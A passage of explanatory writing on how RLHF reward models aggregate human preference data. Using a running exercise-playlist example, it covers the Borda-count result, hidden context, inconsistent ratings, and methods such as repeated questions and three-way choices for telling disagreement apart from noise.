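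Agreement between annotators can't show whether they guessed correctly what users wanted. A separate group of annotators, who produced none of InstructGPT's training data, agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% among those who did produce it. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the annotators and used them to predict the choices of the rest. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data. The annotators therefore judged answers in similar ways, but they could have shared the same wrong idea of what users wanted.

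Annotators marked about 8% of the requests in the reward model's training data as ambiguous. They might well not have marked the exercise playlist, because anyone who pictures a run can fill in the missing detail without noticing it was missing. Early on, OpenAI's team also asked annotators whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Judging whether a playlist suits someone's exercise requires the same kind of speculation.

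Newer research datasets reduce the guesswork. In Community Alignment, annotators wrote some of the opening requests and all the later messages themselves. They also explained 44% of their choices in writing, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they themselves would prefer to receive. Even so, people paid to write requests may have no particular need for an answer, since an annotator can type "make me an exercise playlist" with no plans to exercise.

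Another approach still uses a stand-in, but gives them a description of the user. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a short description of a person and judged which of two answers to a programming request would serve that person better. This would settle the playlist case if the description mentioned running, but it wouldn't help if the description covered the person's job, age and music collection and left out their plans for the afternoon.

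The most direct way to check whether outsiders judge as users do is to collect judgments from both. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) pairs people's ratings of their own conversations with ratings from three outsiders asked to judge as if they were the users. Most preference datasets contain only one of the two, so developers can't use them to measure how often an outsider would choose differently from the user.

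### Is the choice a preference at all?

Everything above assumes that the person choosing had a preference, even if the record captures it poorly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that researchers should ask whether each choice measures a preference before asking how to combine people's choices. For a choice to measure a preference, they say, people must share an understanding of what they are judging and hold reasonably stable attitudes, and the way of asking must not distort their answers.

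People can understand even an ordinary word like "helpful" differently. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, one annotator takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Asked for the more helpful playlist, one person might choose the list with notes on each song's tempo, and another the list that is ready to play. They could choose differently even if they had identical tastes in music and playlists. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the problem, because each person would apply the same meaning again and appear consistent.

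In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) call "alignment" an "empty signifier", a term from political theory for a word that everyone can support because it has no fixed meaning. They found that research teams handle such words in opposite ways. Researchers at Anthropic named helpfulness and harmlessness as goals but mostly let crowdworkers decide what the words meant. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions using web searches, OpenAI gave its contractors a video and detailed instructions to make their comparisons more consistent. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset treats votes on the discussion site Reddit as a sign of helpfulness, although voters weren't given a definition of it.

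Kirk and colleagues recommend choosing between these approaches according to what the data is for. A detailed definition suits a developer who wants to apply one standard, and an open one suits a researcher who wants to see how people differ. Both make a single choice harder to interpret. Annotators given a detailed definition may choose an answer they personally dislike because it fits the instructions. If the definition is open, nobody can tell whether two annotators disagree about the playlists or about what the word means.

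Researchers have known for longer that the condition of stable attitudes can fail. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political question at different times. He concluded that they had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference on the spot based on whatever catches their attention. Someone choosing music for stretching who compares two playlists of slow songs by unfamiliar artists may have no preference, or may form one because she likes a song title.

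Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in AI training data, using PRISM's ratings from 1 to 100. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated identical or very similar exchanges, and in 136 of these (20%) the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers then examined 44 pairs that matched exactly but had clearly different ratings. They attributed 57% of these to the absence of any real attitude and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. These percentages describe only inconsistent ratings, not PRISM's ratings as a whole. The classification also depended partly on the subject: a large change in the rating of a greeting counted as a missing attitude because there is little in a greeting to have an attitude about. But participants may have rated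 the greeting against the other answers on the screen, which may have been better on one occasion than on another.

How a question is asked can also distort the answer. People may have to choose when they have no preference, or answer before they have had time to think. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. In an extreme case, one participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. When participants rated two requests with the same meaning, their ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

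In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes results in one direction rather than averaging out, but they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

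Both datasets contain ratings, which may be less stable than choices. A runner could give the fast list 80 on Monday and 60 on Thursday and still prefer it to the slow list on both days. The small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives more direct evidence about choices. It suggests that strong preferences usually last a few days, while slight ones often don't.

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices. If someone chooses the fast list 75% of the time, the model can treat this as a weak preference for it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often a fair way to treat preferences that people form on the spot, but they object that it also assigns a preference to people who have none and can teach a reward model to respond to wording or to the order of the answers. They also don't think careless annotators explain all the inconsistencies, which remained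 among people who had passed attention checks.

A runner who stretches one day in four and picks the fast list only on the other days would also pick it 75% of the time. She would look inconsistent if a test didn't record what she was about to do, although she has two firm preferences and always acts on them. Treating her as having a weak preference for fast music would give her the wrong list every time she stretches.

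Ghafouri and colleagues expect their three conditions to hold reasonably well when one answer is clearly better, which they think is true of many comparisons in training. If one playlist consists of real songs and the other of titles the assistant made up, almost no meaning of "helpful" favours the second, and few people would change their minds later. A stand-in would choose correctly without knowing anything about the user. But the runner and the person stretching would make the same choice, so even a perfectly reliable record of it would contain no information about how they differ.

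## What does a reward model learn when people mean different things?

Even if every choice in the data reliably recorded what someone wanted, a reward model would still have to turn opposite choices into one score for each answer. Suppose that 60% of the people who type "make me an exercise playlist" are about to run and 40% are about to stretch. The assistant can write a fast list, a slow list, or a mixed list that opens with fast songs and winds down. The table gives each list a utility, a number for how good it is for the person who gets it.

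| Playlist | Runners (60%) | Stretchers (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Mixed | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The last column is the expected utility, the average over all users. For the mixed list it is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, which makes it the best choice on average for an assistant that has to give everyone the same list. An assistant that knew what each person was about to do could give every user a list worth 10. These averages assume that a runner's 10 is as good as a stretcher's 10, which would be hard to establish for real people.

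### Choices with a hidden cause

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens when people like these supply the training data. The usual theory gives each answer one utility, u(a). Theirs gives it a utility u(a, z), where z stands for the hidden context. A person in context z picks whichever answer has the higher utility for that z, and is equally likely to pick either if they tie. The reward model receives the choice without z, so it can learn only from the pooled probability:

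p(a, b) = the share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share in which they are equal

Runners always choose fast over mixed and mixed over slow, and stretchers always choose the reverse. In the pooled choices, fast therefore beats mixed, mixed beats slow, and fast beats slow, each 60% of the time. A runner loses only 2 points by getting the mixed list instead of the fast one, while a stretcher gains 4, but the pooled choices don't include those amounts.

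In this model, hidden context can be who the annotator is, information the annotator had that the reward model lacked (such as the day of the week), which instructions the annotator was following, or a passing lapse of judgement. So the pooled data would show the same 60% whether 60% of users are runners or every user runs three days in five.

### The score follows average wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues' central result, Theorem 3.1, is that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against all the answers, including itself, which counts as a tie:

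- Fast: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.567
- Mixed: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.5
- Slow: (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.433

The fast list comes first, although the mixed list has the higher average utility.

The name comes from a voting rule in which, with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. A hundred playlist users would give the fast list 120 points, the mixed list 100 and the slow list 80, which is the same order. Fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores to everyone's choices has this effect even if nobody at the company chose the voting rule.

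The proof is based on the point where training stops. Training raises an answer's score each time it is chosen and lowers the score each time it is rejected. These changes balance when the answer's total wins predicted from the scores, across all its opponents, equal its actual total. An answer with more total wins must then have a higher score, because the formula can predict more wins only if the score is higher.

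The predictions for individual pairs can be wrong. For the three playlists, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for fast, 0 for mixed and −0.27 for slow. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that fast beats mixed 57% of the time and beats slow 63% of the time, when the true figure is 60% for both. No set of scores could produce three 60% results. If fast beats mixed 60% of the time and mixed beats slow 60% of the time, the formula requires fast to beat slow about 69% of the time, so the fitted scores are a compromise that gets each playlist's total wins right.

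These gaps are small, but later training can magnify them. If the starting model gives the three lists equally often and the penalty for drifting from that model has a weight, β, of 0.1, the optimal assistant gives the fast list about 93% of the time, even though it is the worst of the three for someone who wants to stretch.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of answers appears equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training data contain few comparisons for any one request, so a real reward model can only approximate the result.

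Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on an artificial problem with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made it either twice the number or zero. Each option's average utility therefore equalled its number, and the option at 1 had the highest average. But an option just below 0.8 had a Borda count of about 0.9, while the option at 1 had only 0.55, because it lost to nearly every other option on half the tosses. The trained model's scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average utility.

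They also ran a test on real conversations from a public Anthropic dataset. Annotators had compared some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so the hidden context was the standard they applied. In the original data, a reward model could often infer the standard from the request, because most requests in the harmlessness half were attempts to get the assistant to misbehave. Similarly, it could infer what a playlist user wanted if the user added "for my run". To remove the clue, they had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

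They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to requests designed to trick an assistant into doing harm. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. This shows that a developer can pool two sensible sets of labels and get a reward model that follows neither standard consistently. It isn't specific evidence for the Borda count, because many ways of combining two standards would give a result in between.

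### What happens to a strong need

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company behind it asks users which answers they find more helpful, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income U.S. students pay for college. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This change benefits the majority slightly but deprives low-income students of information they need to work out how to afford college.

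The paper suggests that 80% of the users might be high-income but doesn't quantify the benefits. If the information lowered each high-income student's utility by 1 point and raised each low-income student's by 20, including it would raise average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but a response that included it would still lose 80% of its comparisons.

Ranking by Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are only two answers. With three or more, majorities outvoting minorities can't fully explain the problem, because the Borda count can depart from the average even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a constructed case in which 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the others, and everyone values answer C at 2. The averages are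 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. Yet B has the highest Borda count, 0.6 against 0.57 for A, because 90% of people prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C.

Proposition 3.5 in the same paper gives a more general explanation. It rewrites the Borda count as an average over people, like expected utility, except that it first replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers:

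BC(a) = the average over z of F_z(u(a, z))

Here F_z(u) is the share of answers that a person in context z considers worse than one with utility u, with ties counting half. With three playlists, each person's favourite gets 0.833, their second choice 0.5 and their last choice 0.167. The fast list's Borda count is 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 0.167, which is 0.567 again. The mixed list has a utility of 8 for a runner, nearly as much as her favourite, and 4 for someone stretching, but it gets 0.5 from each because it is their second choice.

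Percentiles can't go below 0 or above 100, so they shrink strong preferences most. Suppose a user's utilities for all possible answers follow a bell curve. An answer two standard deviations above her average is better than 97.7% of the others. Doubling that advantage to four standard deviations makes it better than 99.997%, which adds only about 2.3 percentage points to its count.

Now suppose that stretchers find fast music unbearable, so the fast list is worth −100 to them instead of 0. Its average utility falls from 6 to −34. Every stretcher was already choosing the other lists over it, so the choices and the scores stay the same. No method of training on these choices could fix that, because the same choices fit both sets of utilities.

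People in this model always choose the answer that is better for them, however slight the difference. Real choices are noisier when the difference is small, as the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested, and this noise carries some information about how strong a preference is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by assuming that each type of user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. In one example, 90% of people slightly prefer the second of two answers, with utilities of 0.5 and 1, while the other 10% find the second answer offensive, with utilities of 0.5 and −10. The majority picks the second answer only 62% of the time, and the minority almost never does. The second answer's average utility is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first, but it still wins 56% of all comparisons because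 the minority makes only a tenth of the choices, however strongly it objects.

Giving little weight to extreme preferences is sometimes desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that an assistant that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A few people who felt strongly enough about an answer could impose it on everyone else. But whether a strong preference should get less weight depends on the reason for it. A low-income student's need for financial aid is a better reason than a fanatic's devotion to a cause, yet the percentile treats both the same way.

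The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Social choice theorists have long known this, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point it out for preference data. Stretchers prefer slow to mixed and mixed to fast. If they answer honestly, the fast list wins and they get their last choice. If they all claim to prefer the mixed list to the slow one, the mixed list beats the slow list every time and its Borda count rises to 0.633, above the fast list's 0.567. The stretchers then get a list worth 4 to them instead of 0. To do this on purpose, they would have to know roughly how everyone else chooses and act together, which seems unlikely among paid annotators who may never use the assistant. It is easier to imagine among a product's users, if enough of them cared how it answered a particular question.

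### The winner depends on the other candidates

An answer's Borda count is an average over the answers it is compared with, so it can change when those answers change. Suppose the assistant produces two more slow playlists, both worse for everybody than the original slow list. One is worth −1 to runners and 9 to stretchers, and the other is worth −2 to runners and 8 to stretchers.

| Playlist | Runners | Stretchers | Average | Borda count, three lists | Borda count, five lists |
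|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.567 | 0.58 |
| Mixed | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.433 | 0.66 |
| Slow, weaker | −1 | 9 | 3 | – | 0.46 |
| Slow, weakest | −2 | 8 | 2 | – | 0.26 |

The original slow list goes from last place to first, even though people's preferences have not changed and 60% still prefer the fast list to it. Everyone, including the runners, prefers the original slow list to the two weaker ones, so it wins every comparison with them, while the fast list wins only 60%. The reward model would now give its highest score to a playlist with an average utility of 4, although the fast and mixed lists both have higher averages.

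How often each kind of playlist comes up matters more here than the number of playlists. If the three original lists appear equally often, the slow list overtakes the fast one once the two weaker slow lists together make up more than a quarter of the candidates. A developer who changes the settings that control how the candidate answers vary could cross that threshold without noticing.

Direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on choices without a separate reward model, has the same weakness. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it ranks answers by a Borda count that weights each opposing answer by how often it appears in the data. This ranking applies to how much training raises each answer's probability relative to the starting model, so an answer that the starting model gave very often could stay common even if another gained more.

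They stress that collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user judge three answers, A, B and C. The first type gives them utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4, so B has the highest average utility, at 5, compared with 4.5 for A and 4 for C. When C makes up 2% of the candidates and A and B share the rest equally, the method ranks B above A. When C's share rises to 4%, the method ranks A above B, even with infinitely many comparisons. The ranking of A and B can also flip if people choose a little more randomly while their utilities stay the same.

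Shirali and colleagues tested how often this could matter outside invented examples, using opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's utility for every option from the share of the group that picked it. They then calculated the Borda counts under different assumptions about how often each option would come up in comparisons. Changing those frequencies could alter the ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions (20%) and the winner in 136 (9%). Among the questions where the ranking could change, half needed a shift of less than 23 percentage points from some options to others. With four options, a shift of about that size could take one option from 25% of the candidates to just under 48%.

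In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all four options were equally frequent, the Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. But these utilities came from how many people picked each option, not how much anyone cared, so the average is a less reliable standard here than in an example where someone specifies the utilities. The survey result is better evidence that the Borda count is sensitive to sampling than that it gives worse answers. The 20% is also weak evidence of how often AI training goes wrong, since the candidates in preference data are whole pieces of text rather than a fixed list of options.

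A compromise can rank higher or lower by Borda count than by average utility. In the example with three playlists, the mixed list had the highest average but not the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues describe the opposite case, with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium-length ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Yet the medium summary has the highest Borda count, because it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with each of the others. So developers can't assume that pooled training favours either the middle option or the majority's first choice.

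In practice, the candidates usually come from the assistant itself or from similar models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that independently generated answers tend to be similar, and that some kinds of answer rarely appear. If an assistant mostly writes fast playlists when someone asks for exercise music, the comparisons will contain many weaker fast lists. If the two extra playlists had been fast ones that everybody liked less than the original fast list, the original's Borda count would have risen to 0.74. The comparisons could therefore reinforce a model's existing habits even if every person chose honestly.

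### When pooling gets the order right

None of this means that pooling always distorts the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 describes a broad set of cases where the reward model ranks answers exactly as expected utility would. For each answer, take the difference between what it is worth to a particular person and what it is worth on average:

ε(a) = u(a, z) − (the average utility of a)

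The theorem requires these differences to be independent and identically distributed across answers. "Identically distributed" means that opinions are spread out in the same way for every answer. "Independent" means that how far someone's opinion of one answer departs from the average doesn't help predict their opinion of another. The theorem also requires that two answers' differences are sometimes nearly equal, a technical condition that bell curves and most other ordinary distributions meet.

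Suppose everyone who asks for the playlist is a runner, and the candidates are three fast lists of different songs. One list is better put together than the others, but each runner also likes or dislikes particular songs, and her taste for the songs on one list doesn't predict her taste for those on another. The better list beats each of the others more than half the time, because these individual tastes are as likely to favour one list as another. It also does at least as well as either rival against any third list, since runners' liking for it has a higher average and the same spread. It therefore has the highest Borda count, whichever candidates are in the data.

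Runners and stretchers break both conditions. The fast list is worth 4 more than its average to a runner and 6 less to a stretcher, while the slow list is worth 4 less than its average to a runner and 6 more to a stretcher. If you know what someone thinks of one list, you can work out what they think of the other, so the differences aren't independent. They aren't identically distributed either, since opinions of the mixed list vary much less, from 1.6 above its average to 2.4 below.

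The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for pooling to work. If a runner is in a good mood and likes every playlist 3 points more, her differences are no longer independent, but the 3 points cancel out in every comparison, so her choices stay the same. Hidden context causes problems when it changes how people rank the answers and the changes are correlated across answers. Differences in circumstances and values are likely to do this. Someone who prefers religious advice, for instance, will favour every religious answer over every secular one. An accidental click or a moment's inattention will usually behave more like noise.

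Even when the conditions fail, the reward model can be right about most pairs. Shirali and colleagues trained models on real chatbot conversations, with preference labels from three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A randomly chosen type labelled each pair, and the reward model learned from the pooled labels without any record of which type had supplied them. It agreed with the average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, while direct preference optimisation agreed on only 67.4%. A method built to recover the average, which needed labels from all three types, raised these figures to only 93.9% and 71.7%, so pooling itself seems to have lowered agreement by about four percentage points. The remaining error presumably came from the ordinary difficulty of learning from limited data. The simulated users differed only in the length they liked, and the test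 counted every pair equally, so a reward model could do well on it and still fail on the few requests where a mistake matters most.

Correcting the ranking in the three-playlist example replaces the fast list with the mixed one, which raises the average value from 6 to 6.4. Giving each person the right list would raise it to 10. Most of the loss therefore comes from giving everyone the same answer, and a better way of pooling preferences can't fix that. The ranking matters more with the five playlists, where the list the reward model scores highest is worth only 4 on average.

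A developer can rely on the reassuring theorem only for some kinds of hidden context, and can't tell from one pair of answers which kind is in the data. A 60–40 split could come from runners who find two techno lists almost equally good, or from a mix of runners and stretchers, where each group needs the list that the other can't use. The reward model would learn the same gap between the two scores in both cases.

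## What further data would separate disagreement from noise?

When 60% of choices favour the fast playlist over the slow one, at least three populations could have produced the split. Everyone might be similarly unsure, each choosing the fast list 60% of the time. Or 60% might be runners who always choose the fast list and 40% stretchers who never do. Or 80% might have no preference and pick at random because they have to give an answer, while the other 20% always choose the fast list.

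A developer should respond differently to each. If everyone is unsure, one playlist could serve them all, and more labels would average out the noise. Runners and stretchers need different playlists. People with no preference would be happy with either list, so their random picks only add noise. This is what a developer could measure in each case:

| Measurement | Everyone unsure | Runners and stretchers | Mostly no preference |
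|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that favour the fast list | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two different people choose the same list | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| One person chooses the same list twice | 52% | 100% | 60% |
| People who say "no preference" when they can | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The 52% is the chance that two independent choices match (0.6² + 0.4²). Most preference data cover only the top two rows, where the three populations look identical. Real people's answers would be less clear-cut than the table's, since someone who is unsure might well press a "no preference" button too.

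### What anonymous choices leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much remains undetermined after a split on one pair of answers. They score choosing the fast list as +1, choosing the slow list as −1 and no preference as 0, then consider what each person's average would be over many repetitions. The mean of these averages across people is μ, and their variance, τ, measures lasting disagreement. The share of "no preference" responses is α.

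Anonymous forced choices determine only μ, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the playlists. The share α could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ anything from 0 to 0.96 − α. τ is 0 for the unsure population and 0.96, the maximum, for the runners and stretchers. If two populations produce the same anonymous choices, any test that uses those choices to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

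Anonymous choices also don't determine which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3.4 with a case of two answers. One answer is worth 0 to everybody. The other might be worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, averaging 1, or it might be worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, averaging −1. Each person picks the answer that is better for them, so the choices split 50–50 in both cases. A learning method would therefore receive the same data and produce the same ranking in both cases, and that ranking must be wrong in at least one of them, however many comparisons the method had.

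That proof assumes people never choose the answer that is worse for them. Real choices are noisier when a preference is weak. Shirali and colleagues show that the result still holds with this noise, for any model in which the chance of choosing an answer changes continuously with its advantage, including the Bradley-Terry model. In their example, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer and 10% find it offensive. That answer wins 56% of comparisons despite having the lower average utility. It would also win 56% if everyone preferred it by the same 0.24 points, but then it would be the better answer.

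A developer can learn slightly more from comparisons among three or more answers. No single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the three 60–40 splits that runners and stretchers produce, so a developer with enough data could rule out a population of identical, unsure people. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses a term called "triangle-curl" that is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and suggests estimating it as a diagnostic. But the test would miss some disagreements. If half the population had exactly opposite tastes to the other half, every pair would split 50–50 and the model would fit perfectly.

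### Asking the same person twice

Given the table, one remedy is to show some people the same two playlists again. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts herself, equals τ/2. For the unsure population, both rates are 48%, so τ is 0. For the runners and stretchers, the rates are 48% and 0%, so τ is 0.96.

Most real populations would fall in between. Suppose runners choose the fast list 90% of the time and stretchers choose it 15% of the time, which again gives 60% overall. On average, a person would contradict herself 21% of the time. That is 27 percentage points below 48%, so τ is 0.54. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the disagreement would have persisted if they had been asked again.

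The formula assumes that a person's two choices are independent once her type is fixed. Someone who remembers her first choice may repeat it to be consistent, which would make noise look like disagreement. A longer gap between the questions reduces this problem but gives her circumstances more time to change. If every user runs three days in five and stretches on the others, asking twice an hour apart would make them look like two fixed groups, while asking twice several weeks apart would make them look like one unsure group. Lasting disagreement also may not be about what users want. Saravanan and colleagues point out that it could come from annotators who consistently interpret the instructions differently.

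Repeating questions can also require many labels. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many would guarantee the right decision between averaging out noise, personalising the answer, and asking for more information. For a single pair of answers, with τ and α each at least 0.1 away from the developer's cut-offs, the worst-case bound for 95% confidence is about 15,000 repeated choices and 61,000 ordinary ones. Their simulations used 512 ordinary labels per pair, at most 64 repeats, and at most 64 responses that allowed "no preference". Even these smaller numbers are far above the three to five annotators per pair in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. In the simulations, which had no human participants, only the combination of repeats and a "no preference" option reliably identified all three situations.

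Shirali and colleagues reduce the cost by pooling information across requests. Their method needs records of which two choices came from the same person, but the choices can be about different things. They train a model on these pairs to predict how likely one person is to choose particular answers in two comparisons, then apply it to the same comparison twice, as if the person had repeated it. For the playlists, the chance of choosing the fast list both times would be 0.6 with runners and stretchers, and 0.36 with the unsure population. The chance that two different people would both choose it is 0.6², or 0.36. Subtracting this leaves 0.24 for the runners and stretchers and 0 for the unsure population. The result is the variance in people's choice probabilities, which the researchers convert into V, the variance in the score gaps behind those choices.

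They use V to correct direct preference optimisation. The ordinary method treats the pooled share as if everyone had the same score gap. Shirali and colleagues add a term for disagreement:

P(A chosen over B) ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V

Here d is the average score gap, σ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model, and σ″ is its curvature. Suppose half the population has a gap of 2.41 and the other half −0.41, so d is 1 and V is 2. The ordinary formula predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, the corrected one predicts 64%, and the true share is 66%. A developer who ignored the disagreement would infer from that 66% that the average gap is only 0.65.

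The correction is less accurate when disagreements are extreme. For the answer that offends 10% of people, it predicts a 72% share, when the true share is 56%. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with three types of user. Ordinary direct preference optimisation favoured compromise answers with a lower average utility, while the corrected method favoured better ones. A stronger correction than the theory calls for worked even better.

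They can recover the average exactly, instead of approximating it, if they have more information about annotators. Their exact method needs a label from every type of user on every pair, but it uses only the pairs where all the types agree. Suppose, as before, that runners and stretchers are equally common and choose the fast list 90% and 15% of the time. Both choose fast on 13.5% of occasions (0.9 × 0.15) and both choose slow on 8.5% (0.1 × 0.85). The logarithm of 13.5/8.5 is 0.46, which equals the runners' score gap plus the stretchers', so the average gap is 0.23. The two types disagree on the other 78% of occasions, and the method discards those labels.

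Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods cannot avoid this waste. When there are more than three types of user, each following the Bradley-Terry model, any such method that trains the assistant directly and would reach the right answer with unlimited data must discard every disagreement. Including the disagreements makes better use of limited data, but the result may be wrong however much data the developer collects.

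Their language-model test avoided most of this loss of labels because the users were simulated. The researchers kept drawing new choices from the three types until all three agreed, so every pair got a usable label. The improvement of about four percentage points in that test therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer had to throw away most of its labels. As a more practical approach, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the data. That uses every choice but requires the developer to know the types and train several models.

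### Offering a third answer

Another option is to ask each person only once but show them three answers instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this can reveal differences in people's preferences that pairs of answers don't, even if the developer doesn't know who made which choice.

One approach is to describe each answer by features, such as a playlist's tempo, and assume that a person's score for it is a weighted sum of those features. The aim is to recover how the weights vary across the population. If half the people have one set of weights and the other half have the exact opposite, people's choices between any two answers split 50–50. A developer couldn't use those splits to distinguish these people from a population that likes everything equally.

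Suppose the lists differ only in tempo, with fast at +1, medium at 0 and slow at −1. Half the users have a weight of 3 on tempo and the other half −3. When users choose among all three lists, just under 48% pick the fast one, the same share pick the slow one, and about 5% pick the medium one. If the weights were only 1 and −1, about 24% would pick the medium list, and if nobody cared about tempo, a third would. Every pairwise comparison would be 50–50 in all three cases, but the medium list's share shows how strongly the two halves disagree. Measuring that share requires only each person's favourite of the three, not a full ranking.

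The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 paper by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, requires several assumptions. The weighted sum must be the right model of people's scores, and each person must choose according to the version of the Bradley-Terry formula for three or more options. Someone who picks the medium list because a middle option feels safe would break this assumption and make the disagreement look milder than it is. Extreme weights must also be rare enough, as they are in bell curves and most other common distributions. The answers must vary in enough ways to separate people's tastes, and the answers someone sees can't depend on their tastes. That last condition holds when a developer assigns requests at random, but it would probably fail if people typed their own, because those who care most about tempo might mention it more often.

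Whether choice data can reveal which types of people exist in a population depends heavily on the model of choice. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) assumes no parametric model and treats each type as a ranking of the options. Some combinations of rankings then can't be identified from how often people choose each option. For example, half of one population could rank four playlists A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C, while a second population is split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Given any selection of the four playlists, both populations would choose each one at the same rate. To tell the populations apart, a developer would need people's full rankings or several choices linked to the same person.

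Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied pairwise choices from one person can identify that person's weights. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a great many features.

The researchers tested three-way choices with simulated users who picked phrases that suited their personalities. Two exactly opposite personality types each made up 30% of users, and a third made up the other 40%. Each user made one choice. The method alternates between estimating how likely each user is to belong to each type and training a separate assistant for each type, with more weight on its likely members. For the two opposed types, the accuracy of the best-matching assistant rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs to 58.4% for both with three-way choices. For the third type, it fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. When the researchers gave the method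 everyone's true type, accuracy was 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed types and 71.0% for the third. A third option therefore helped where the theory predicts it should, but closed only a small part of the gap between learning from pairs and knowing each user's type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) use "ternary preferences" differently in *TODO*, where the third possibility is a tie between two answers. A tie option corresponds to the last row of the table. It would show that 80% of people had no preference between the playlists, but it wouldn't distinguish a population of runners and stretchers from one that is unsure.

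### Estimating the spread from anonymous choices

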